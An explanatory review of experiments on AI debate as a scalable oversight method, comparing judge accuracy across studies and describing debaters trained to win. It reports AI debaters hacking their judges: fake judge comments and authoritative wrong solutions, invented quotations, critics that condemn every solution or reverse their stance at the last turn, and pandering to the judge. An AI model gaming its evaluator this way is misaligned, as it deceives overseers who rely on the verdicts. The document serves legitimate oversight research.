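Many people already have opinions about masks and vaccines, unlike obscure science fiction stories, so belief bias could affect how they judge debates on these topics. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, such as that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones. They did so before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind.

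| Judges and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream views, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptics, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptics, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Everyone, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Everyone, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Final accuracy was 10 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy. Rahman and colleagues report that this advantage was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics. Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points, but the advantage was larger for people with mainstream views because consultancy made them less accurate. For sceptics, the gap between the methods could easily have arisen by chance (the text gives p = 0.2, although a caption gives p < 0.01).

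Consultants arguing for the wrong answer persuaded judges who had been right to switch in 71 of 140 sessions. Consultants arguing for the right answer persuaded judges who had been wrong to switch in 62 of 83 sessions. True answers were therefore more persuasive than false ones even without an opponent, but not by enough to improve the verdicts overall. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer less often in debates (8.6%) than in consultancies (22.9%).

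Debate was worse at correcting judges who were confident in a wrong answer. Of the judges who began wrong, 62% changed to the right answer if their initial confidence was 40 or less out of 100, but only 33% did if it was 70 or more.

Carro and colleagues chose topics on which people were likely to have weaker opinions, such as quantum computers and 3D-printed organs. The experiment had five versions and 507 participants, each of whom judged a single topic. In the basic debate, 92 people chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers' statements and the debates drew on general knowledge, so there was no hidden text to quote.

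In one debate, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that the government had supported research into such flights and concluded that they weren't viable. The honest debater pointed to Concorde, the supersonic airliner that entered service in 1976. The dishonest debater replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Looking up Concorde would settle this, but the researchers had asked participants not to consult other sources. A debate can therefore narrow to a simple fact that the judge cannot check.

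Before the debate, 41.3% of the 92 judges chose the true statement. This was below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers had written false statements that sounded plausible. After the debate, 57.6% (53 judges) chose the true statement, a statistically significant improvement. But if all 92 had guessed, there would be about a 9% chance that at least 53 were right. The experiment therefore shows that the debate improved people's judgement, but not that it made them more accurate than guessing.

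The number of people who changed their minds in each direction is better evidence for debate than the final score. Of the 54 people who began wrong, 19 switched to the true statement, while only 4 of the 38 who began right switched to the false one. If the debate had merely confused people, the two groups should have switched at similar rates, as they did after consultancy, when 16 of 39 people switched to the true statement and 18 of 41 to the false one.

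Accuracy in the consultancy group fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. That group started ten points higher than the debate group, so it had fewer errors to correct, and the nine-point difference in final accuracy could be due to chance. Prior beliefs also still affected accuracy after the debate. Among people who started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most were still wrong.

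In another version, 89 people read a debate about one aspect of a topic and then answered a question about a different aspect. They were right 58.4% of the time, again not significantly more than half. Carro and colleagues take the similar score as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but their interval for the difference runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better.

### Adding more judges

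The most accurate verdicts in the study by Carro and colleagues came from groups. The researchers sorted 216 people who had already judged debates on their own into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to judges who felt more confident raised these figures only slightly, to 45.8% and 65.3%. After the debate, 47 groups were right with the weighting and 45 without it. With only 72 groups, a 95% interval around the 65.3% figure runs from about 54% to 76%.

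The researchers formed these groups after the experiment, so the voters never met. Across the three versions that supplied the voters, about 59% of individuals were right after the debate. If three such people made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 63% of the time, which is close to what the simple vote achieved. The comparison is rough, because a third of those individuals were not in any group. It gives no sign that shared mistakes made the vote less accurate, but nobody was trying to exploit such mistakes.

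Discussing the debate did not measurably improve the judges' accuracy. In one version, 127 people read a debate, then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. 63.0% were right before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards. In another, 105 people each discussed the debate with two AI models that defended opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Discussion had worked well for the puzzles that Trouche and colleagues used, because people could demonstrate the solutions. The judges in these debates had no way to demonstrate that Concorde had flown.

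### Styles of argument that move verdicts

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a debater can gain votes by exploiting known weaknesses of human judgement. The debates were about four short detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent person whom earlier readers had suspected most. Each of 369 participants read one debate, without seeing the original story, and decided who was guilty. They received a small bonus if they were right.

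In most debates, one side used a manipulative style, which could be the honest or the dishonest side. There were four styles:

- *Anchoring*: the debater builds the later argument around facts the judge heard at the start.
- *Verbosity*: the debater uses more words and detail than the argument needs.
- *Jargon*: the debater uses technical or legal language that adds no substance.
- *Fallacies*: the debater relies on faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.

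When the first speaker used one of these styles, 67% of judges sided with the first speaker, compared with 50% when the second speaker used one. The estimated shift towards the manipulative side is half of this difference, or 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The styles helped whichever side used them, so they could help an honest debater too. But a system that learned to win debates would learn to use them even when they had nothing to do with being right.

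The separate estimates for the four styles range from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant, so the experiment can't show which styles work. The comparison with ordinary debates is also less clear than the overall result. In the 72 verdicts on debates without manipulation, judges sided with the first speaker 71% of the time, compared with 67% when the first speaker was manipulative. The group without manipulation is small, so the difference may be noise.

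Two features of the design probably made the manipulation look stronger than it would be in an ordinary debate. First, the researchers tried every manipulative debate on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulative side and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. Second, they rewrote only the manipulative side's statements, so the opponent was still replying to the original arguments and never pointed out the jargon or the fallacy. In a real debate, a capable opponent could say "my opponent has given you only two options, but there is a third." We don't know how much of the 8.6 points would remain after such a reply.

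Judges rarely noticed the manipulation by themselves. They reported biased argument in 55% of the manipulative debates and 49% of the ordinary ones. Only 30% of those who read a manipulative debate correctly named the side responsible. The judges who did so chose that side less often than the others (48% against 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit. Being familiar with the type of bias did not protect judges from it.

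Overall, about 52% of participants identified the culprit, and the figure was almost the same in debates without manipulation. Liu and colleagues report that judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. They interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker, but there were only four stories, and each was always debated in the same order, so the two in which the accuser spoke first may have been easier. Separating the two explanations would require running the same story in both orders.

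In one story, a guest steals a diamond necklace at a party, leaving marks in the thick carpet from pointed heels. The main innocent suspect is a colonel with large coat pockets. Among participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict, 29 of 34 were right, compared with 4 of 16 who gave other reasons. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges towards physical evidence. This might help, but participants gave their reasons after choosing, and anyone who had chosen the guest would naturally mention the carpet.

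### Whether confidence tracks accuracy

If judges know when they are likely to be wrong, a developer can discard their least confident verdicts and train only on the rest. This would have worked quite well in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. When they kept only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, they retained 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94%. Judges in those debates were, if anything, underconfident.

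In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges were also too cautious at moderate confidence but too sure at high confidence. Answers they gave a probability of 95% or more were right 88% of the time. The judges of COVID-19 claims were overconfident, especially above 80%. Rahman and colleagues scored the judges' confidence ratings with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The ratings scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. A judge who always says 50% scores 0.25, so the ratings were only slightly better than that after debate, and worse after consultancy.

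Judges can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. In the consultancies run by Carro and colleagues, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 while accuracy fell slightly. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68. People who had read a debate were right 61% of the time overall and 75% of the time when their confidence was at least 85, although only 28% of verdicts were that confident. Liu and colleagues did not find that more confident participants were right more often. Those who chose one of the top two of seven confidence ratings were right less than half the time.

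The next table compares the experiments in which judges could not read the source. In all of them, the debaters had information or knowledge that the judge lacked, and the researchers chose the question and both answers in advance.

| Experiment | What the judge had to go on | Where the wrong answer came from | Correct after debate | Most confident verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Arguments and certified quotations | The most tempting option in a reading test | 84% | 88% correct |
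| Khan and colleagues | Arguments and verified quotations | The most tempting option in a reading test | 88% | 94% correct |
| Rahman and colleagues | Arguments with citations, and prior opinions | A claim from a fact-checked collection, called true or false | 70% | Overconfident |
| Carro and colleagues | Arguments and general knowledge | A plausible statement by the researchers | 58% | 75% correct |
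| Liu and colleagues | Arguments and the debaters' accounts of the story | The innocent suspect whom readers suspected most | 52% | Under 50% correct |

Accuracy was highest in the two experiments where software verified the evidence. This fits the view that debate depends on a final claim the judge can check. But the judges in those two experiments were also trained and had no prior opinions, while each person in the last two experiments judged only one debate. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes to accuracy.

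### Error on the final claim alone

All of these experiments measured verdicts on whole debates, and none separately measured how often a judge errs on the final claim. Khan and colleagues point out that their judges weighed a full transcript, whereas judges in the original proposal would weigh only one small part of the argument.

A judge can get a whole debate wrong for reasons unrelated to the final claim. The honest debater may have left out the decisive quotation, or the judge may have misread the question. We can use the list of mistakes compiled by Michael and colleagues to estimate roughly how often judges erred for other reasons. In 9 of the 154 debates, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater, and in 7 the judge followed a false intuition. Some debates may appear in both groups, so judges made at least one of these mistakes in 9 to 16 debates, or 6% to 10%.

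That would be a good result if debaters couldn't choose their questions. But if a dishonest debater could choose among ten such questions, the earlier calculation for independent errors gives a 45% to 67% chance of finding one the judge would get wrong. Participants in these experiments couldn't choose. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters argued for assigned statements, so their results describe average claims, not the worst ones a debater could reach.

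To measure the error that critics worry about, researchers would have to let debaters practise against the judges and let the debaters steer each debate. They could then show new judges the claim on which each debate ended, together with the best short reply from either side.

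## 2024 to 2026: What debaters learn when they are trained to win

Since 2024, several teams have trained AI debaters against a judge, or strengthened the debaters while keeping the judge weak. Nearly all the judges in these experiments were AI models, because training needs far more verdicts than people could give. The main danger is judge hacking, in which a debater wins by exploiting flaws in the judge instead of by being right.

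### Stronger debaters, weaker judges

In 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters by self-play on questions about short stories and found that the training made the judge more accurate. As Kenton and colleagues point out, the researchers assigned each debater an answer, which was wrong half the time. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether training leads a model to choose true answers.

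Another 2024 study led by Kenton had weaker models judge stronger ones on tasks such as mathematics, code and logic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes that study's results as weak or null when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Some of debate's benefit in the story experiments may therefore have come from debaters supplying evidence the judge lacked.

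Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) explain in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* why a judge's accuracy can also be misleading. Current models usually argue for the right answer when they can choose, so a judge who believed everything they said would usually be right, but would reward a lie as much as the truth. The researchers therefore compared the score a model earns by arguing for the true answer with the score it earns by arguing for the false one. On 100 school mathematics problems, arguing for the true answer had a larger advantage in debate than in consultancy, and this advantage grew when the debaters were more persuasive. This was a small test with one judge, and they told the debaters which side to argue instead of training them to win.

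Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, varied the strength of both debaters and judges. They gave each model two Elo ratings, one as a debater and one as a judge. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, a 400-point lead means winning about ten games for every one lost. On the TruthfulQA question set, models with greater general ability were better judges, but their debater ratings were about the same as those of weaker models. Engels and colleagues had expected this because a stronger liar also faces a stronger opponent.

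They then estimated how well oversight would work in a chain, where a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which in turn supervises a still stronger one. Oversight has to succeed at every link, so if each of two links succeeds 80% of the time, the chain succeeds only 64% of the time. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other oversight games. All these rates fall further as the supervised system gets stronger. However, none of the debaters had practised against the judge, so we can't infer from their flat ratings what a debater would learn from thousands of attempts.

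### Training without an opponent

The mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which one model plays both Alice and Bob, tests this directly. It has three conditions:

| Condition | What the judge reads |
|---|---|
| One turn | Alice's solution |
| Two turns | Alice's solution and Bob's critique |
| Three turns | Alice's solution, Bob's critique and Alice's rebuttal |

In every condition, the judge decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. For comparison, the researchers also trained Alice with an answer key.

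With one turn, Alice's accuracy rose at first and then fell, while her reward kept rising. She had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. She relied on shortcuts and an authoritative tone, and added fake comments from the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, such comments appeared about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

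Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), because plain accuracy can hide this kind of failure. Suppose Alice writes 80 correct solutions and 20 wrong ones, and the judge accepts 72 of the correct ones and 18 of the wrong ones. The judge is right 74% of the time. But it accepts 90% of both kinds, so its verdicts carry no information about which solutions are correct. The formula is

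MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct solutions it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1. In the example, 72 × 2 − 18 × 8 = 0, so the judge scores 0. With one turn, the judge's MCC fell steadily during training.

A model can exploit a judge without crude tricks. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), AI judges of school mathematics were also easy to exploit, and the successful hacks were ordinary wrong solutions that a filter for suspicious comments would have missed. Adding more AI judges may not help much either, because a jury can't correct a mistake that its members share. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against one kind of AI judge learned to write outputs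 that also deceived other AI judges.

Kenton and colleagues also trained models on only a fifth of the problems. The results suggested that learning to convince the judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them. Their intuitive explanation is that a judge may make the same exploitable error on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific.

### What an opponent changed

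With Bob's critique, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Alice's best accuracy on problems outside the training set was also slightly higher.

| Training | Alice's best accuracy |
|---|---|
| One turn | 72.6% |
| Two turns | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training with an answer key. The judge could solve 66.7% of these problems, so it was supervising a model that had become better at them than it was. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't tell when to stop training.

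Part of the stability could reflect slower learning, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. But slower learning doesn't easily explain the higher peak. The researchers also played earlier and later versions of Alice and Bob against each other. Bob seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through training and Alice at about 40%, and accuracy held up long after that. They saw no clear sign of the cycles that Irving and colleagues had feared, in which honest debaters forget how to expose lies.

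In another test, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about the usual level. The researchers think solving the problem was an easier way to win than misleading the judge, as supporters of debate would hope. However, they didn't test a dishonest habit acquired in earlier training, which would probably be much harder to override than an instruction.

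Bob's behavior was less reassuring. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he got a higher reward whenever the judge rejected Alice's answer. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems. These quibbles sometimes won him a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

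In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Since only Alice's first answer matters after training, Bob may lie, as long as his attacks make her answers more accurate.

Unlike the 2018 proposal, this game never narrows to a final claim. If Bob finds a flaw in Alice's reasoning, her answer may still be right, and the judge may have to solve the problem to find out. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this loses some of the advantage debate should have in theory.

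### A weaker judge and a third turn

To see how much depends on the judge, the researchers weakened it. They turned off its hidden reasoning and limited its written answer to fewer than fifty words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. Alice hacked this judge faster. A critique from Bob helped, and a rebuttal from Alice helped further. With all three turns, Alice became nearly as accurate as she had been with the stronger judge and two turns. Preliminary tests with the stronger judge had found no benefit from a third turn.

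The rebuttal didn't make the debate more honest. Against the weakened judge, Bob often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from Alice's solution, and Alice answered with accusations and emphatic formatting. But the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it had without the rebuttal. This supports the original stopping rule, under which Alice could have answered Bob's invented quotation before the judge decided. It doesn't show that the rule would be enough, because the judge still got worse during training.

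In a further test, the researchers kept Alice fixed and trained Bob with the answer key. He learned to classify her solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently for Bob to learn from it. Either way, an honest debater may be able to identify the correct answer and still struggle to convince the judge, even in mathematics.

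### Critics who defeat correct answers

Kenton and colleagues got their results only after they limited the length of Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer, Bob won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy fell sharply. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. The researchers think hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. But a short limit may also prevent an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

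In 2026, a second team trained debaters on competition mathematics and saw a similar problem. The debaters were copies of a model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and the judge was a weaker model with 8 billion. In the longest version of the debate, one debater proposed a solution, the other criticised it, the first replied, and the critic then responded once more.

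The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every condition. With the weak judge, the result of debate training fell between those of training on the judge's verdicts without a critic and training with an answer key. But in the longest version of the debate, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. Sometimes it endorsed a solution at first, then condemned it in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge's accuracy held up for longer but followed the same trend.

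These results come from one run of each condition, and the researchers had put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the version without a critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the model could already solve most of the problems before training. They think this is why the other team limited how much the model could reason, which makes the setting less realistic.

Solutions could improve while the judge got worse because Alice's training depends on how much more reward she gets for a correct solution than for a wrong one. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but they still get twice as much reward on average as wrong ones, so Alice has a reason to improve. If the judge accepts 95% of both, Alice gains nothing by being correct. A critic who exaggerates can therefore be less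 harmful than no critic, as long as the judge doesn't end up rejecting everything.

The team blamed the critic's behaviour on the rules, which always rewarded the critic for a rejection and let it speak last. They suggested penalising the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They didn't know whether these changes would produce a sound protocol or only expose subtler ways to cheat.

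Training also doesn't always find the honest strategy when the theory favours it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models of about one billion parameters on prover-estimator debate, using much stronger models to judge the final claims. The debaters settled into strategies that exploited Bob's poor probability estimates or conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou argue that the models' size isn't the only cause, and that training may not reach an equilibrium even when the rewards favour it. But these models are weak evidence about capable debaters, because before training the one playing Bob sometimes failed to state a valid probability.

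### Why judges mostly accept wrong answers

Elasky and colleagues studied critics that are free to agree with the solution they review. One model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a puzzle about coloured grids. A copy of that model decides whether the solution is correct and explains why, and a weaker model judges. The judge sees the problem and the solution, so the debaters have no hidden evidence. The researchers didn't train any of the models.

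They measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong solutions. The F1 score for correct solutions combines the share of solutions the judge labelled correct that really were correct with the share of all correct solutions that it labelled correct. The score for wrong solutions is calculated the same way. The researchers also had another AI model review a sample of the judge's correct verdicts to see how often the judge had done its own checking.

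| Debater and judge | Task | Debate's gain over consultancy (points) | Judge did its own checking: consultancy | Judge did its own checking: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Grids | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
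| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the last two pairs, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge mostly summarised its arguments. Five pairs are too few to separate the effects of these two conditions from each other or from general ability. The size of the gain also depends on the judge. For the first pair, it fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 with simpler instructions for the judge, and to 3.3 with a stronger judge and the original instructions. In both cases, the judge did better at consultancy, so it needed the critic less.

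The judges' most common mistake was to accept a wrong solution. It made up at least 70% of the judge's errors in 14 of the 20 combinations tested (five pairs, each in four formats). A judge who hears only the proposer tends to check the cases the proposer has already checked. In one problem, a program had to build a tree of connected points in which certain sizes added up to a requested total. For three points, the smallest possible total is 5, but the program also accepted requests for 3. Without a critic, the judge checked the examples in the problem and one trivial case, then accepted the program. After the critic explained the minimum, the judge tried three points with a requested total of 3 and found the error.

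When debate helped, it was mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. These wrongful acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points as a share of all verdicts, while wrongful rejections hardly changed. Elasky and colleagues consider wrongful acceptance the more serious error in training, because it rewards flawed reasoning. The trained critics in the other experiments pushed the judge towards wrongful rejection instead, so the judge's typical error depends on what the rules reward.

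In one case from the gpt-oss pair, the judge was wrong about something close to a simple final claim. A program of a few lines gave the right answer for every positive number, but for the input 0 it printed 4 instead of 1. The critic named this input but misstated what the program would print. To settle the dispute, the judge only had to follow the program for that one input. Instead, it invented a special rule for 0 that the program didn't contain and accepted the solution with 99% confidence.

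In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems in an update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* Debate now helped in five of eight combinations of models and subject. But the judges relied heavily on the critic. In three of the model pairs, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 78% to 90% when the critic was right and 47% to 56% when it was wrong. Problems that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too, but Elasky and colleagues also suspect that the judge often accepted the critic's view without evaluating it.

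In these tests, later rebuttals added nothing to the critic's first statement. Kenton and colleagues found that a third turn helped, but the results are compatible because their judge was deliberately weak and their debaters were learning to exploit it. A commenter objected that the game by Elasky and colleagues wasn't adversarial, since the critic could agree with the proposer. Elasky and colleagues accepted this and said they wanted to train models on both kinds of game. Their results show that a second opinion can help a weak judge, but they don't show whether it still helps when the critic is skilled at lying.

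Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, go further and remove the contest between debaters. Two models that disagree look for the premise or step behind their disagreement, and either may adopt the other's answer. On expert-level questions, weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with a debate in which neither model could change its answer. The method relies on the models to follow instructions and reason reliably. The judge will nearly always accept an answer both models agree on, so two dishonest models could get a false answer accepted by agreeing on it.

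### A judge who can have statements checked

One experiment from 2026 is especially relevant to the dispute about final claims because the judge could have single statements checked. The experimenter used an AI model to write page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. The debaters could read the descriptions, but the judge couldn't. After the debate, the judge could ask another AI model, the checker, whether the description supported particular statements. The checker replied "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

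The debaters had 70 billion parameters. One judge was the same model, and the other had 8 billion. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Statements the judge could check | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

Each figure comes from 318 debates. A few checks made both judges worse, although the larger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates with 20 checks each.

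The experimenter then looked at debates that a judge had got right without checks and wrong with them. In about 80% of these cases, the smaller judge had asked the checker about a statement by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant. The checker confirmed it, and the judge wrongly inferred that the dishonest debater had the better case. For example, one debate was about whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened an alliance's economy. Confirming that the alliance lost its supply of tin wouldn't settle this, because it may have gained more by learning to smelt iron.

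The larger judge was more often misled by the checker's mistakes, which caused about 60% of its new errors. In one case, the judge asked the checker whether a state had paid a penalty without dispute. The description mentioned the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it, so the checker should have replied "not addressed". It replied "no", which made an honest debater appear to be lying.

The larger judge's extra errors are therefore stronger evidence about unreliable checking than about debate. The bad inferences come mostly from a weak judge whose results worsened only modestly. But nobody had trained these debaters to exploit the checks. A debater who learned that confirmed statements impress the judge would have a reason to make many true but irrelevant ones, like the debater in Kovařík and Carey's model who reveals only true facts. Checking a statement correctly helps only if the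 judge also understands what follows from it. Under the 2018 rules, narrowing the debate should establish what follows from the final claim before the debate reaches it. Here, the judge instead picked a statement from an ordinary debate after it had ended.

### Arguing for what the model believes

In most experiments, lying means defending an answer that the researchers know is wrong. But a model that sincerely believes the wrong answer isn't lying in the ordinary sense. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* separates lying from sincere error by using subjective questions and recording the models' opinions before the debates. The models were more persuasive when they defended their own opinions, but in pairwise comparisons, arguments against their opinions received higher ratings for quality.

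The first result helps an honest debater who knows the truth, because the opponent has to argue against its own belief. If both debaters run on the same weights and share a false belief, the same effect helps the wrong side. It is also doubtful that the advantage would last, because insincere arguments got higher quality ratings and training might teach a debater to argue persuasively for either side. When the models could choose a side, they tended to pick the one they expected the judge to favour over the one they believed. A trained debater would have even more reason to do this, because agreeing with the judge is an easy way to win.

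### From AI judges to people

Human judges might do better or worse than the AI judges in these results. A person would probably notice a comment that pretends to come from the judge. Carro and colleagues found that debate corrected people's judgements but not those of weaker AI models. However, people share some of the weaknesses that trained debaters exploited. In the story experiments by Parrish and colleagues, longer arguments won more votes whether right or wrong. An ordinary wrong solution that looks right could fool either kind of judge.

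Models trained this way can mislead people too. Wen and colleagues, cited by Kenton and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning from human feedback can teach models to give convincing but factually flawed answers. Those models had no opponent, so the result corresponds to the one-turn condition. None of the experiments described here trained debaters with human judges to test whether a critic would prevent this.

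The AI judges also had much in common with the debaters. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data, and that the gap between people and a superhuman system may lead to different kinds of failure. Elasky and colleagues always used a judge and critic from the same family of models, which may help them understand each other but also make them more likely to miss the same errors. A human judge would share fewer blind spots with the debaters but might be unable to follow their arguments.

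These differences matter less if AI models do most of the judging in practice. In their post, Kenton and colleagues expect current AI systems to judge the training of the next generation, because people can't read attempts that run to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes). People would design the debate's rules, audit the results and revise the protocol, so they would have to notice when the judge was being fooled. In these experiments, researchers noticed because they had an answer key. Without one, an auditor of the one-turn condition would have seen only Alice's rising reward and the transcripts.
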